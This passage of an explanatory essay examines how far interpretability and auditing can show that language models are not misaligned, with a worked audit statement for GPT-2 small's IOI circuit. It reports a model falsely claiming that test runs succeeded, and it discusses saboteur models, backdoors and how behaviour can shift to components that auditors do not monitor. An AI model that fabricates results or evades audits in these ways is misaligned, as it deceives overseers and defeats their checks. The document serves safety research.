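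More recent assessments have relied on verbal descriptions of activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an automated investigator that reads transcripts together with such descriptions. In one case, the model wrote that a game strategy had won in its test runs, although it could not run the game. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the runs as invented. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot of the model.

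Descriptions of a model's activations can give auditors useful leads, but they don't identify a circuit. They show at most that the activations contain certain information, so an auditor would still need interventions to show that the information affected the output. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments.

### What auditing exercises show

Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models that it deliberately made to misbehave. The February risk report summarises several exercises:

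- Human investigators found the concerning behaviour, and its root cause, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned. This was the only major exercise in which researchers had worked extensively to make the misaligned trait hard to discover.
- An automated behavioural audit identified concerning behaviours in Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 7 of 10 cases. Instructions in the prompt had produced these behaviours.
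- The same kind of audit rated four misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than their baselines. A brief manual review found highly concerning behaviour in all four, but it also found less severe problems in all four baselines.
- A human working with an automated agent found all three saboteurs among five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had not explicitly trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour.

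These results are good evidence that auditors can find some hidden problems without a complete circuit. But finding a behaviour is easier than showing that no other component can produce it, and most of these models were not designed to resist detection. Anthropic also notes that it used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and that more capable models are the most likely to evade an audit.

According to the February report, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks it likely, but not certain, that this would have revealed coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It doesn't think the investigation is likely to have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers didn't study. It expects backdoors, harmful behaviours that a specific trigger sets off, to be especially difficult to find.

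Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown as very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had already examined its models' internals, but behaviour outside the usual tests still changed its overall judgement.

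Outside reviewers also examine these arguments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an independent review by the evaluator METR. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts on a later model are more confident than the company's methods justify. One objection is that many of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Similarly, two circuit searches that both use single ablations may agree because they miss the same backup.

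### How much assurance to expect

Researchers disagree about how much they can eventually learn from circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. If it is true, backups are further parts of the mechanism for researchers to explain. But the complexity results suggest that an explanation humans could understand may still take a lot of computation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

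Neel Nanda, who co-wrote several studies of patching and self-repair, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deception but can still add a useful layer of protection. This argument doesn't require complete circuits. If behavioural tests miss one in ten dangerous models and an internal check misses half of all dangerous models, the two together would miss one in twenty, as long as their failures are independent. But if both use the same prompts, they may both miss a behaviour that those prompts don't trigger, and the internal check would then add much less.

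Joshi and colleagues want researchers to limit causal claims to what their interventions support. In their example, if a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations changes whether the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

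They recommend that researchers specify the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that these interventions can't distinguish. For example, if the quantity is the change in y and the auditor allows only zero ablations, DUPLICATE and COMPENSATING belong to the same set. If the auditor also allows denoising, the two can be distinguished.

Such limited claims are still useful to a developer who has to judge how a model will behave on untested prompts, because the developer can use them to choose further tests. Broader claims would not remove the uncertainty about those prompts. The present evidence supports using circuits as one layer of protection, as Nanda proposes, and reporting them with the limits that Joshi and colleagues recommend, but it gives little support for clearing a model on the basis of a circuit alone.

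### How training could add redundancy

An audit describes one set of weights, and further training can change how redundant the components are. In a variation on DUPLICATE, A1 = w₁x, A2 = w₂x and y = min(1, A1 + A2), with both weights equal to 0.5. When x is 1, ablating either component lowers y from 1 to 0.5, so an auditor who tests them separately finds both.

Suppose training now ablates A1 on some runs and A2 on others, and penalises the network whenever y falls below 1. Both weights have to rise to at least 1 to avoid the penalty. If they stop at 1, the result is DUPLICATE, and ablating one component at a time identifies neither. Training with dropout could have a similar effect.

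Alternatively, suppose an audit links A1 to an unwanted behaviour, and developers penalise activity in A1 while other training still rewards y = 1. The network can satisfy both objectives by lowering w₁ to 0 and raising w₂ to 1. This moves the behaviour to A2 without adding redundancy. If developers monitored only A1, the training would appear to have worked.

These examples show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common they are. Ordinary training without deliberate ablations can produce compensation, as it did in Chinchilla and OLMo 7B. But neither study trained a model against a discovered circuit, so they don't show how strongly such training would affect redundancy.

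Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some audit methods out of training. According to the February risk report, Anthropic did not directly train Opus 4.6 to look good to its automated monitors. Developers should also repeat a circuit audit, including the search for backup components, after any substantial further training, because rechecking only the original components would miss a behaviour that had moved to others.

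### A worked audit statement

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is harmless, but researchers have tested it thoroughly enough to show what a careful audit statement would look like. Suppose an auditor wants to understand, and perhaps disable, the model's ability to choose the indirect object.

The statement should begin with its scope. The behaviour is ranking the indirect object above the subject on sentences like those Wang and colleagues used, and the score is the average logit difference (3.56 in the intact model). The circuit consists only of attention heads, so the statement doesn't cover what the MLP layers contribute. The results come from several studies that used different ablations, so the auditor should name the ablation used for each result.

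| Claim | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| Participation | **Supported for name mover L9H9.** Inserting its clean output into a run on a prompt with different names raises the score by 2.575 on average. |
| Sufficiency | **Supported on average.** With heads outside the circuit set to averages from sentences with three different names, the circuit scores within 0.46 of the full model. |
| Necessity | **Not supported for any single head.** Replacing one head's output with its output on a prompt with different names lowers the average score by at most 1.214, which isn't enough to put the wrong name ahead. |
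| Removal | **Supported on average for the whole circuit.** Replacing all 26 outputs in the same way lowers the score by 4.75, enough to put the wrong name ahead. **Not supported for the three name movers alone.** Mean-ablating them lowers the score by only 5%. |
| Exclusivity | **Not supported.** Some further ablations affect the circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09. |
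| Absence | **Not supported, even after removing the circuit.** The tests cover a narrow set of sentences, and other prompts might activate another mechanism. |

The statement should also list the eight known backup name movers and describe how researchers searched for them. Nobody has tested every combination of these heads and the name movers with the rest of the network, so the auditor can't claim the list is complete.

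Based on this evidence, the auditor should advise against disabling only the name movers. Ablating all 26 heads would be more effective on these sentences, but the auditor would first need to test it on new prompts and measure the damage to other abilities. Removing the copy-suppression head L10H7, for example, would probably make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.
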